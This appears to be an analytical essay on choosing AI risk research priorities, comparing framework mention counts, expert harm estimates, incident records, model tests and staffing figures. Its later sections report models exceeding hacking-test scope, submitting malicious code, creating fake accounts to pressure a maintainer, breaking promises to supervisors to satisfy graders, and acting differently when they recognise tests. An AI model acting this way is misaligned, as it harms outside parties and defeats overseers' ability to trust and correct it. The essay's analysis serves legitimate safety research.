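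Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's definition of safety leaves out racial harm. But the definitions given to the language model had already separated the two. Safety meant protecting highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, while research on discrimination belonged to ethics. Each paper could have only one label, so a study of racial bias in a chatbot would normally be labeled ethics, however dangerous its author thought the bias was.

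Silva and Oduro call these definitions the study's main design decision and base them on how institutions now use the word "safety". The count of eight papers is somewhat informative, because a paper on misuse could have mentioned in its abstract that the misuse affects some racial groups more than others. But it does not show that AI researchers wrote only eight papers about race.

More than half (55%) of the collection's 254 papers that focus on race appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. This result depends less on the definition of safety. About one paper in 12 at the ethics conferences focused on race, compared with one in 600 at the others. Silva and Oduro had said in advance that a rise in such research at the mainstream conferences alongside safety research would count against their argument, and they report that this didn't happen.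 Someone who reads only papers from the large technical conferences will therefore see very little work on racial harm.

Silva and Oduro support their claim that the subject matters with documented harms, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and with a philosophical argument about whose lives the idea of "humanity" has traditionally included. A reader persuaded by these may well think that 254 papers out of 69,290 are far too few.

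The two studies also disagree about how much safety research there is, so people can cite a respectable count to argue either that there is a lot or that there is little. For 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard classify about 12% of papers as safety research, and Silva and Oduro classify 6.4%. The conferences overlap but aren't identical, and the definitions differ more. Chalkidis and Søgaard count discrimination, toxic language and factual errors as safety topics, while Silva and Oduro assign discrimination to ethics.

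### Laws and company policies

We might expect governments to give more weight to the risks that matter to voters or that could do the most damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project behind the Repository, used a language model to compare documents from AGORA with the same 24 subdomains, so we can compare the two collections directly. AGORA is a collection of AI laws, standards and other governance texts maintained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table gives each subdomain's rank by document share in the 2025 version of the Repository and its position in AGORA.

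| Subdomain | Rank in the Repository (of 24) | Position in AGORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromise of privacy | 2 | Five most covered |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 4 | Five most covered |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Joint 11 | Five most covered |
| Lack of transparency | Joint 14 | Five most covered |
| Governance failure | 18 | Five most covered |
| Power centralisation | Joint 7 | Five least covered |
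| Environmental harm | 10 | Five least covered |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 13 | Five least covered |
| Multi-agent risks | 23 | Five least covered |
| AI welfare and rights | 24 | Five least covered |

The two collections' rankings are similar at the bottom of the list and for privacy and robustness, but for few other risks. Discrimination comes first in the Repository but isn't in AGORA's top five. Power centralisation is fairly prominent among the frameworks but is one of the least covered risks in governance documents.

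Many of these differences make sense given what a law can do. A legislator can require a company to secure its systems, test them and explain their decisions. A rule against AI making human creativity seem less valuable would be much harder to write. Governments may also be reluctant to write about the concentration of power when they could gain that power themselves. So a count of laws partly measures how easy a risk is to regulate, and may also reflect governments' own interests.

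The high position of governance failure looks especially doubtful. The subdomain covers the risk that rules and oversight won't keep up with AI. Almost every law on AI sets up rules or oversight, so a language model could easily label a document as covering governance failure when it only describes governance. Human reviewers have had the same problem. For the Repository, Slattery and colleagues discarded an entry that read "governance - regulation" because its source never explained how regulation was a risk. Somebody would need to read a sample of the AGORA documents to find out how often the model made this mistake.

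AI companies seem to prioritize different risks in different documents. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical reports for seven families of AI models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main safety concern from the start. Developers also publish frameworks for deciding when a model would be too dangerous to release, but Silva and Oduro note that these concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are partial exceptions.

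The two kinds of document are consistent, because a technical report describes how a model behaves in ordinary use, while a release framework deals with dangers that might justify stopping a release. Counting only the reports would suggest that companies take discrimination very seriously, and counting only the frameworks would suggest that they ignore it, because each count reflects what the documents were written to cover.

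The MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends using the Repository to find out which AI risks exist, and a separate survey of experts to find out which ones matter most.

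## AI risk counts compared with expert estimates of harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also asked 272 AI experts how much harm each of 24 risks might do by 2030 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). These are the same 24 subdomains that the AI Risk Repository counts in published frameworks, so we can check whether the risks that frameworks mention most are the ones experts expect to do the most harm.

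### How the experts estimated harm

Experts needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk to qualify. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' recommendations, and 163 completed the survey. The other panel members volunteered through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked at companies building the most advanced AI.

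The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The first round was in September 2025, with two more in October and November. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons behind them. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, gives definitions of each level for ten kinds of harm. These are the definitions for two of them:

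| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion |

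The other eight include damage to democracy, civil rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. They answered first for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then for one with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

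The study ranks risks by mean severity, which is the sum of each severity level's number multiplied by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 has a mean severity of 2.55.

Mean severity differs from expected harm because the severity levels are spaced very unevenly. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. If all the harm were deaths, the first would kill fewer than 100 people and the second would kill more than 500,000 on average. The probability of catastrophe is therefore a useful second measure.

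### Severity and document share

The comparison below is a new calculation from the two sets of published figures. It lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual and the share of documents in the 2025 version of the Repository that mention each one.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Share of documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
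| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 21% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 57% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 41% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 37% |

On average, 36% of the documents mention each of the five most severe risks, compared with 35% for all 24 risks. If those five had also been the most mentioned, the average would have been 57%.

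Weapons and cyberattacks, counted as one risk, is the only risk among both the five most mentioned and the five most severe. The other four most mentioned risks are discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of robustness, and disinformation and surveillance. Picking five of the 24 risks at random would, on average, also include about one of the five most severe (25/24), so by this test mention counts do no better than chance.

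Using the probability of catastrophe gives a similar result. Saeri and colleagues' figures imply a probability of about 17% for misalignment, and the trade news site PPC Land reports 17% for environmental harm and 14% for governance failure. With these added to the table, the rank correlation between probability of catastrophe and document share across all eight risks is about 0.2, ranging from 0.05 to 0.33 depending on how the three risks close to 17% are ordered. With eight risks, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. These eight also come mostly from the top of the severity ranking, which makes any relationship harder to see.

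The nine documents added to the Repository since these shares were calculated can't have changed them much. Even if all nine mentioned dangerous capabilities, that risk's share would have risen only to about 35%, which is roughly average.

### Why the comparison is weak

Five risks are too few to detect a moderate relationship. If five risks were drawn at random from the Repository, their average document share would fall between roughly 29% and 41% about two thirds of the time. The observed average of 36% is good evidence against a close match between mentions and severity, but a loose match could easily have been missed. A rank correlation across all 24 risks would be a better test. The study's data are public, although the paper gives exact severities only for the top five and shows the rest in a chart.

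The ranking is also uncertain. The five mean severities differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the intervals for the probability of catastrophe overlap heavily. False information ranks fifth by mean severity but no higher than eighth by probability of catastrophe. Replacing it with misalignment would raise the average document share of the five risks from 36% to 38%.

How the Repository classifies its entries matters more. Its weapons and cyberattacks subdomain covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, while its dangerous capabilities subdomain covers what an AI system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The experts could rate both risks highly, and did, but the Repository's reviewers had to put each entry in a single subdomain.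 Some warnings about dangerous capabilities were therefore probably counted under weapons and cyberattacks.

Merging the two would produce a risk that appears in at least 57% of documents and is among the most severe. This would remove the most striking mismatch in the table, dangerous capabilities. But competitive dynamics would still be among the most severe risks and the least mentioned, so the way risks are categorized doesn't explain all of the mismatch.

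Broad categories such as weapons and cyberattacks can also make mentions and severity look more closely related than they are. The broader a category is, the more reasons authors have to mention it and the more ways experts can imagine it leading to a catastrophe.

Finally, the severity scale stops at 5, so an attack that kills two million people and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic, although extinction would kill about 4,000 times as many. If experts think that misalignment could end humanity but false information couldn't, neither of the study's two measures captures this difference. A ranking by expected deaths might therefore look quite different, and might match the document counts better or worse.

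### What experts worry about

Besides rating severity, all 272 experts chose the risks that most concerned them, up to three from the list of 24. If everyone had chosen three at random, an average of 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each risk. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%).

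Three of these five are also among the five that the panel rated most severe, and two are among the five that the frameworks mention most. With lists this short, an overlap of two or more happens by chance about 27% of the time, and an overlap of three or more about 4% of the time. So the experts' concerns seem to match the panel's severity ratings somewhat better than they match the frameworks' mention counts. This isn't very surprising, because the same people supplied both the concerns and the ratings.

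The gap between concern and severity was unusually large for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity. One explanation that Saeri and colleagues offer is salience. Experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their concerns from the whole list, so outside their fields they may have picked the risks that came to mind most easily. This would be an example of the availability heuristic. Far more people have seen others rely on chatbots than have first-hand knowledge of AI security flaws.

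Another possibility is that the experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't cover well. Loneliness and the loss of skills, for example, develop gradually and are hard to measure in casualties or dollars.

The experts' comments suggest that they also understood "concern" in different ways. One chose loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years. Another chose risks already doing damage. An expert who thinks overreliance is nearly certain but mild could reasonably list it among her top concerns and still rate its severity low. Salience could therefore explain the gap between eighth and 20th, but so could these different understandings of "concern".

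### AI welfare

AI welfare appears in 3% of the Repository's documents, the lowest share of any risk, and the experts also gave it a low severity. These two results come from different flaws, and neither is much evidence of how important the risk is.

None of the ten kinds of harm in the survey could happen to an AI system, so the instructions told experts to rate AI welfare in the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI. Many found this difficult. Some rated harm to AI systems, while others rated harm to people who wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts for this reason, and warn readers not to take its low rating to mean that it is unimportant.

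The problem would have remained even if the experts had understood the question perfectly. One expert thought the risk would almost certainly come to nothing, but that if developers did create systems capable of suffering, they might immediately cause far more suffering than all factory farming to date. Someone who puts the chance of this at one in a million can move only a millionth of the probability from level 1 to level 5, which raises the mean severity by 0.000004. Yet the expected harm, which is that chance multiplied by the amount of suffering this expert had in mind, could be very large.

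Other experts disagreed about whether AI systems have any welfare to harm, as well as about the scale. One thought current systems very probably have none, but expected confused decisions about AI welfare to cause some harm to people before 2030 and possibly catastrophic harm in the 2030s. Another put the neglect of AI welfare among their top three concerns. Averaging such answers hides this disagreement, which another round of the survey would be unlikely to settle.

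The document count has a different problem, which is that it doesn't show why a framework omits a risk. A framework's author might leave out AI welfare because she has considered it and dismissed it, because she covers only harm to humans, or because she has never thought about it. The same is true of animals, which the severity scale also leaves out. Anyone who wants to know how much these risks matter has to ask who can suffer and how much before counting documents or polling experts who were thinking about humans.

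### How reliable the experts are

The comparison uses the experts' ratings as its measure of harm, so errors in the ratings could hide a real relationship between counts and harm or create a false one. The study can't yet be checked against what happened, because only about a fifth of the five-year period had passed by the end of 2026.

The experts' definition of catastrophe included, besides mass deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion and the collapse of democracy or privacy. Some readers have overstated what the estimates show. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI becoming dangerously capable with weapons or doing enough damage to kill millions of people, but an expert who expected an enormously expensive cyberattack in which nobody died could have contributed to that figure.

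The main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these chances as if the risks were independent, because they are likely to be correlated. For example, a single AI-assisted pandemic could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

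Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, putting the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues. The highest of these is about a sixtieth of the experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. At least part of the gap is due to different definitions, since one tournament required about 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe. When Saeri and colleagues tested their own scale, they had to raise the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

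Saeri and colleagues also say that the experts' estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is fairly weak reassurance, because estimates of 2% and 20% would also agree to within an order of magnitude, and a government would probably treat them very differently.

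Superforecasters have a poor recent record on AI, although people often trust them over experts when the two disagree, because they have made accurate predictions on many subjects. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Still, Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

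For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the experts' estimates just because superforecasters give lower ones. If the panel made the same mistake as other experts, it may even have assumed that AI would improve more slowly than it has. But Todd scored forecasts of what AI would achieve, and harm also depends on how well people defend themselves. An expert could correctly predict that models will find thousands of software flaws and still overestimate the damage, because defenders can use the same models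 to fix those flaws. So the scores support the experts' judgment of capabilities much more than their probabilities of catastrophe.

Calibration matters less when risks are only being compared with each other. If every expert doubled every probability of catastrophe, the order of the risks would stay the same. Biases that differ between risks are more of a problem because they can change the order. Experts rated only their own fields, so 68 people rated competitive dynamics and 120 rated dangerous capabilities, and only some rated both. If people who study competition between AI companies are generally more pessimistic than people who study privacy, competitive dynamics will rank higher than privacy even if the two risks are equally dangerous. Having everyone rate the same few risks would have helped correct for this.

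Vasco Grilo raised another possible source of uneven bias in a comment on Slattery's forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). He wondered how much the probabilities would change if the experts had considered all causes of each harm instead of only AI. If they would not change much, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

This objection has some force for power centralisation, inequality and fraud, which were all serious problems before AI, but much less for misalignment or competition between AI developers, which can't exist without AI. It could therefore affect the ranking of the risks as well as the overall level of the estimates. A panel member raised a similar question about a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them get transplants. They asked whether the harm should include every resulting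 death or only the deaths beyond those expected with the most plausible alternative, a blood test that these patients' insurance might not cover. Experts who answered this question differently were estimating different things.

The experts may also share mistakes, since they read many of the same papers and the survey used the Repository's definitions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 120 people who rated dangerous capabilities would provide about as much information as three independent experts. The published intervals come from resampling the experts' answers, so they reflect how much the experts differ but not any errors they share.

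The Delphi method could make this better or worse, because seeing a chart of other people's ratings encourages conformity, as in an information cascade, but reading their reasons lets an expert learn something new. One expert raised their rating of how vulnerable schools are from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the comments, citing specific reasons such as the sensitivity of student records. Another saw the group's ratings on AI welfare and kept their own. Anonymity also makes it harder to defer to famous colleagues.

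The experts' severity ratings matched the document shares poorly, which is mild evidence that the experts were not just repeating the frameworks. They may still have been drawing on other literature, such as papers on a single risk, which the Repository excludes.

A funder would still need to know how tractable each risk is, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. The scenario with practical safeguards gives only a hint. The probability of catastrophe falls from 16.6% under business as usual to 7% for competitive dynamics, and from 17% to 12% for environmental harm. The safeguards therefore help about twice as much with competitive dynamics, even though the two risks look about equally dangerous under business as usual.

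That could mean competition between AI developers is easier to manage than environmental damage from data centres. But the survey did not define "pragmatic" safeguards, so one expert may have pictured an international treaty and another a voluntary code of conduct. The fall in probability also measures the effect of everything governments and companies might reasonably do, and one more researcher would contribute only a small and unknown part of that effect.

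## Other signals for choosing alignment research

Experts' estimates of harm can help a funder see which AI risks look worst, but not what one more researcher could do about them. This limitation matters a lot for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because much of it aims to prevent failures that haven't hurt anybody yet. Funders can also look at records of AI systems misbehaving, tests of models, ratings of research topics, and the number of people already working on each topic. None of these directly measures the value of adding a researcher, but each provides evidence about harm, tractability or neglectedness that a mention count leaves out.

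### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. People send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that scans the world's news automatically. An event usually has to interest a journalist before it enters either record, so the totals mostly count events that made the news. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Part of the rise may reflect wider use of AI, as well as any change in journalists' interest.

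The totals would be more useful if the records also gave each incident's severity and the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Here are two invented years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses of AI systems | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Severe incidents | 1 | 6 |
| Severe incidents per million uses | 0.1 | 0.15 |

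The number of incidents doubled, but each use was half as likely to cause one. Severe incidents rose sixfold, becoming more common even per use. An engineer who wants to know whether the systems are getting safer should look at the rates, while a funder interested in expected harm should look mainly at the number of severe incidents.

Outsiders rarely know the exposure, but AI companies keep transcripts of what their models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

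Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case as bad.

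Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower for almost the same set of incidents. The lower rate is misleading because about 98% of the transcripts in the wider search weren't flagged for signs of internet access. A model can't break into a company's network if it has no connection to it, so those transcripts provide little evidence of what Claude does when it could break in.

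A much smaller test produced a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Neither this rate nor the earlier rate of one in 47,000 applies to ordinary use, because in both cases the testers had asked for hacking and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

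Severity is also hard to code, because a database can rate either the harm an incident caused or the harm it could have caused. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted, so the incident would score zero for actual harm but much higher for potential harm. Potential harm seems the better basis for choosing research, although estimating it requires the guesswork that incident records are supposed to avoid.

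The cause of an incident also matters because it determines which research would help. The same outside partner built all four tests in Anthropic's own report, so the incidents are partly repeats of a single accident. If the misconfiguration was the main cause, better test environments would prevent a repeat. But if the models were willing to attack systems they had reason to think were real, that is a problem for alignment research.

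Companies have an interest in how people answer that question. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic described incidents like these as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

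### Tests of models

Researchers can also look for a dangerous tendency before it does any damage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for one such tendency that can arise in reinforcement learning, where an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to work out what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Watching the model work won't usually reveal this, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

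Højmark and colleagues separated the two aims by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another on documents that said the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise much more often than the second.

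They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they compared an open OpenAI model with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one.

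For a funder, the increase is more useful than any single percentage, because developers keep using more reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that such training can make models follow the grader, but weaker evidence about the models people use, which do get safety training. The trend also varied across the study's programming tests. The 78 points aren't a probability of harm, since a broken promise in a test may correspond to anything from sloppy code to sabotage.

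Models can also recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into models partly because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a trap. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports a similar problem when AISI replayed its hacking scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. Their better results could come from better behaviour, spotting the test, or both.

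Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

Tests of ability have a different weakness: models outgrow them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

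### From today's failures to later harm

Even an accurate test applies only to the model tested. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing.

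The reason a risk is low matters when choosing research. How often a model does damage depends on how often it attempts sabotage and how often it succeeds. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 10% of its opportunities and succeeds in one attempt in 1,000, so it does damage in 0.01% of opportunities. Its successor attempts sabotage in only 1% of opportunities, which is a tenfold improvement if we count only attempts. But half of its attempts succeed, so it does damage in 0.5% of opportunities, 50 times as often as the first model.

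A judgment that rests on models' limited capabilities may also become outdated quickly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on limited capabilities too. By November 2026, METR still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research was low, but it thought the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

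Judging by today's failures can also lead us to overestimate later harm. METR noticed that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. Such mistakes will probably become rarer as models improve, and companies have a strong incentive to fix them because customers complain. A research programme on misread instructions could therefore look very valuable this year but be nearly pointless two years from now.

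Frequent failures therefore aren't necessarily the ones that most need alignment research. Failures that get worse or harder to notice as models become more capable deserve more weight. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Those views are consistent if the hardest problems appear only in stronger systems, but in that case no test of a current model can settle how serious those problems are. The best a tester can do is repeat the same test on successive versions and see whether the results improve or worsen, as Højmark and colleagues did.

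### Ratings of research topics

The Delphi study asked experts about risks, but a funder has to choose which work to support. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and elsewhere, had 53 experts from universities, companies and civil society rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability, with each expert rating only some of them.

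The most promising areas were mostly about early warning and monitoring. They included tests for specific dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and deception, research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents.

With 53 experts and 105 areas, the exact order can't mean very much. If each expert rated 20 areas, each area would get about ten ratings. If ratings on a five-point scale typically differ by one point from the average, two areas would have to be almost 0.9 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. The survey could separate the top of the list from the bottom, but could hardly distinguish the 30th area from the 50th.

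Experts also often rate the kind of work they do themselves. Someone who has spent five years on agent oversight knows more than most people about whether it is tractable, but also has a stronger motive to believe that it is.

Health researchers have a more detailed way to do this. In the 2000s Igor Rudan and colleagues developed a method for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, usually called CHNRI. Experts propose research questions and then score each one on five criteria:

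- whether a study could answer the question
- whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or measure
- whether health services could deliver it
- how much of the disease burden it could remove
- whether the benefits would reach disadvantaged people

In the usual version, "yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and experts skip questions they don't feel able to judge. Each criterion's score is the average over all experts, and the overall score is the average of the five criteria scores. Other people affected by the research, such as patients or officials, can give some criteria more weight.

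Its main advantage over a single tractability rating is that it separates several ways research can fail. For example, a team might find a reliable way to measure reward-seeking but no way to train it out, or it might find a fix that companies don't use because it makes their models slower. Two experts who both call this work "fairly intractable" could have different obstacles in mind, which would call for different grants.

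But with averaging, a question that scores 1 on four criteria and 0 on deliverability gets 0.8 overall, although nobody would benefit from the answer. Multiplying the first four scores instead would give 0, which is more sensible because each step depends on the others.

More important work can also be less tractable. In *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the security company Irregular rated priorities in the field. The most cost-effective ones were fairly basic, such as shared resources, testing protocols and incident response procedures. The most important ones tended to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many were also among the hardest to carry out. A funder with $200,000 and a government with $200 million could reasonably choose different projects from the same ratings.

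Experts can rate only the topics a survey lists. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) collected unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risks, from planning to mitigation, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They warn that an area with few listed problems isn't necessarily less important or better developed, because people may understand it too poorly to say clearly what its problems are yet. A survey that left out such a topic would get no rating for it, so surveys should at least ask experts what is missing.

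### Staffing and funding

Counting the people already working on a topic is a natural way to judge how neglected it is. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent, so two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on taking models apart and explaining the computations inside them. *the ai infrastructure security shortlist*, an essay on securing the computers that run AI models, estimates perhaps 40 to 60 for that area, which includes detecting and stopping AI systems that run outside their developers' control.

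In the allocation model with logarithmic returns, the marginal value of work on a topic is inversely proportional to the number of people working on it. If infrastructure security and reverse engineering were equally important and tractable, one more person would add about three times as much value in infrastructure security. Across the full range of the estimates, the ratio would run from 1.7 to 5.

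The comparison between the two fields depends heavily on the unit. The essay estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced infrastructure security, so many must have worked on it part-time or moved on. A funder who counted names would wrongly conclude that the two fields were about the same size. The two estimates also come from different authors who used different rules. The infrastructure figure covers only work relevant to existential risk, and a broader definition would include many ordinary security engineers.

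Counts of outputs and staff also depend on how work is labelled. *Reverse engineering* lists 30 recent outputs, one of which is about building AI agents that audit other models. Another reviewer could easily have counted that output, and the people who produced it, under model testing. Companies can relabel work on a much larger scale. If a company with 50 safety researchers decides that 100 engineers who reduce factual errors also work on "safety", its published number triples even though nobody's work has changed. A team's work can also change without a change of label, as when an interpretability team stops reverse-engineering models and starts building monitors.

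Funding figures have similar faults. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas. This figure is useful to other donors, but it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own researchers and computers. The same amount of money also buys different amounts of work. A million dollars could support a small group of doctoral students for several years, or a senior researcher at a leading company for a much shorter time.

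Staffing figures are still better than counts of papers for judging how neglected a research area is, because they measure effort and don't depend on how often people publish. To rely less on team names, an analyst can ask a sample of researchers what they did last month and classify them by their answers.

### The value of finding out

A funder who can't tell which programme is better may be able to find out before she commits. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before a decision. Suppose programme A will prevent either 10 or 2 units of harm, with equal chances, and programme B will prevent 5. If she has to choose without finding out more, A is better because it prevents 6 units on average.

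Suppose a pilot study would reveal which kind of programme A is. If A prevents 10 units, she chooses A. If it prevents only 2, she chooses B, which prevents 5. On average she prevents (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 units, which is 1.5 more than without the pilot, so the knowledge is worth up to 1.5 units. She should pay for the pilot if the same money would prevent less than 1.5 units elsewhere.

Real pilots can give wrong results. If this one is right 80% of the time, a good result raises A's expected value to 8.4 and a bad result lowers it to 3.6. She still switches to B after a bad result, but her average is now 6.7, so the pilot is worth 0.7 units. At 60% accuracy, A is worth 5.2 units even after a bad result, so she would choose A either way and the pilot would be worth nothing. The pilot can affect her choice only if its accuracy is above 62.5%. A mention count that pointed to the better programme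 60% of the time would be some evidence, but it would not change her decision.

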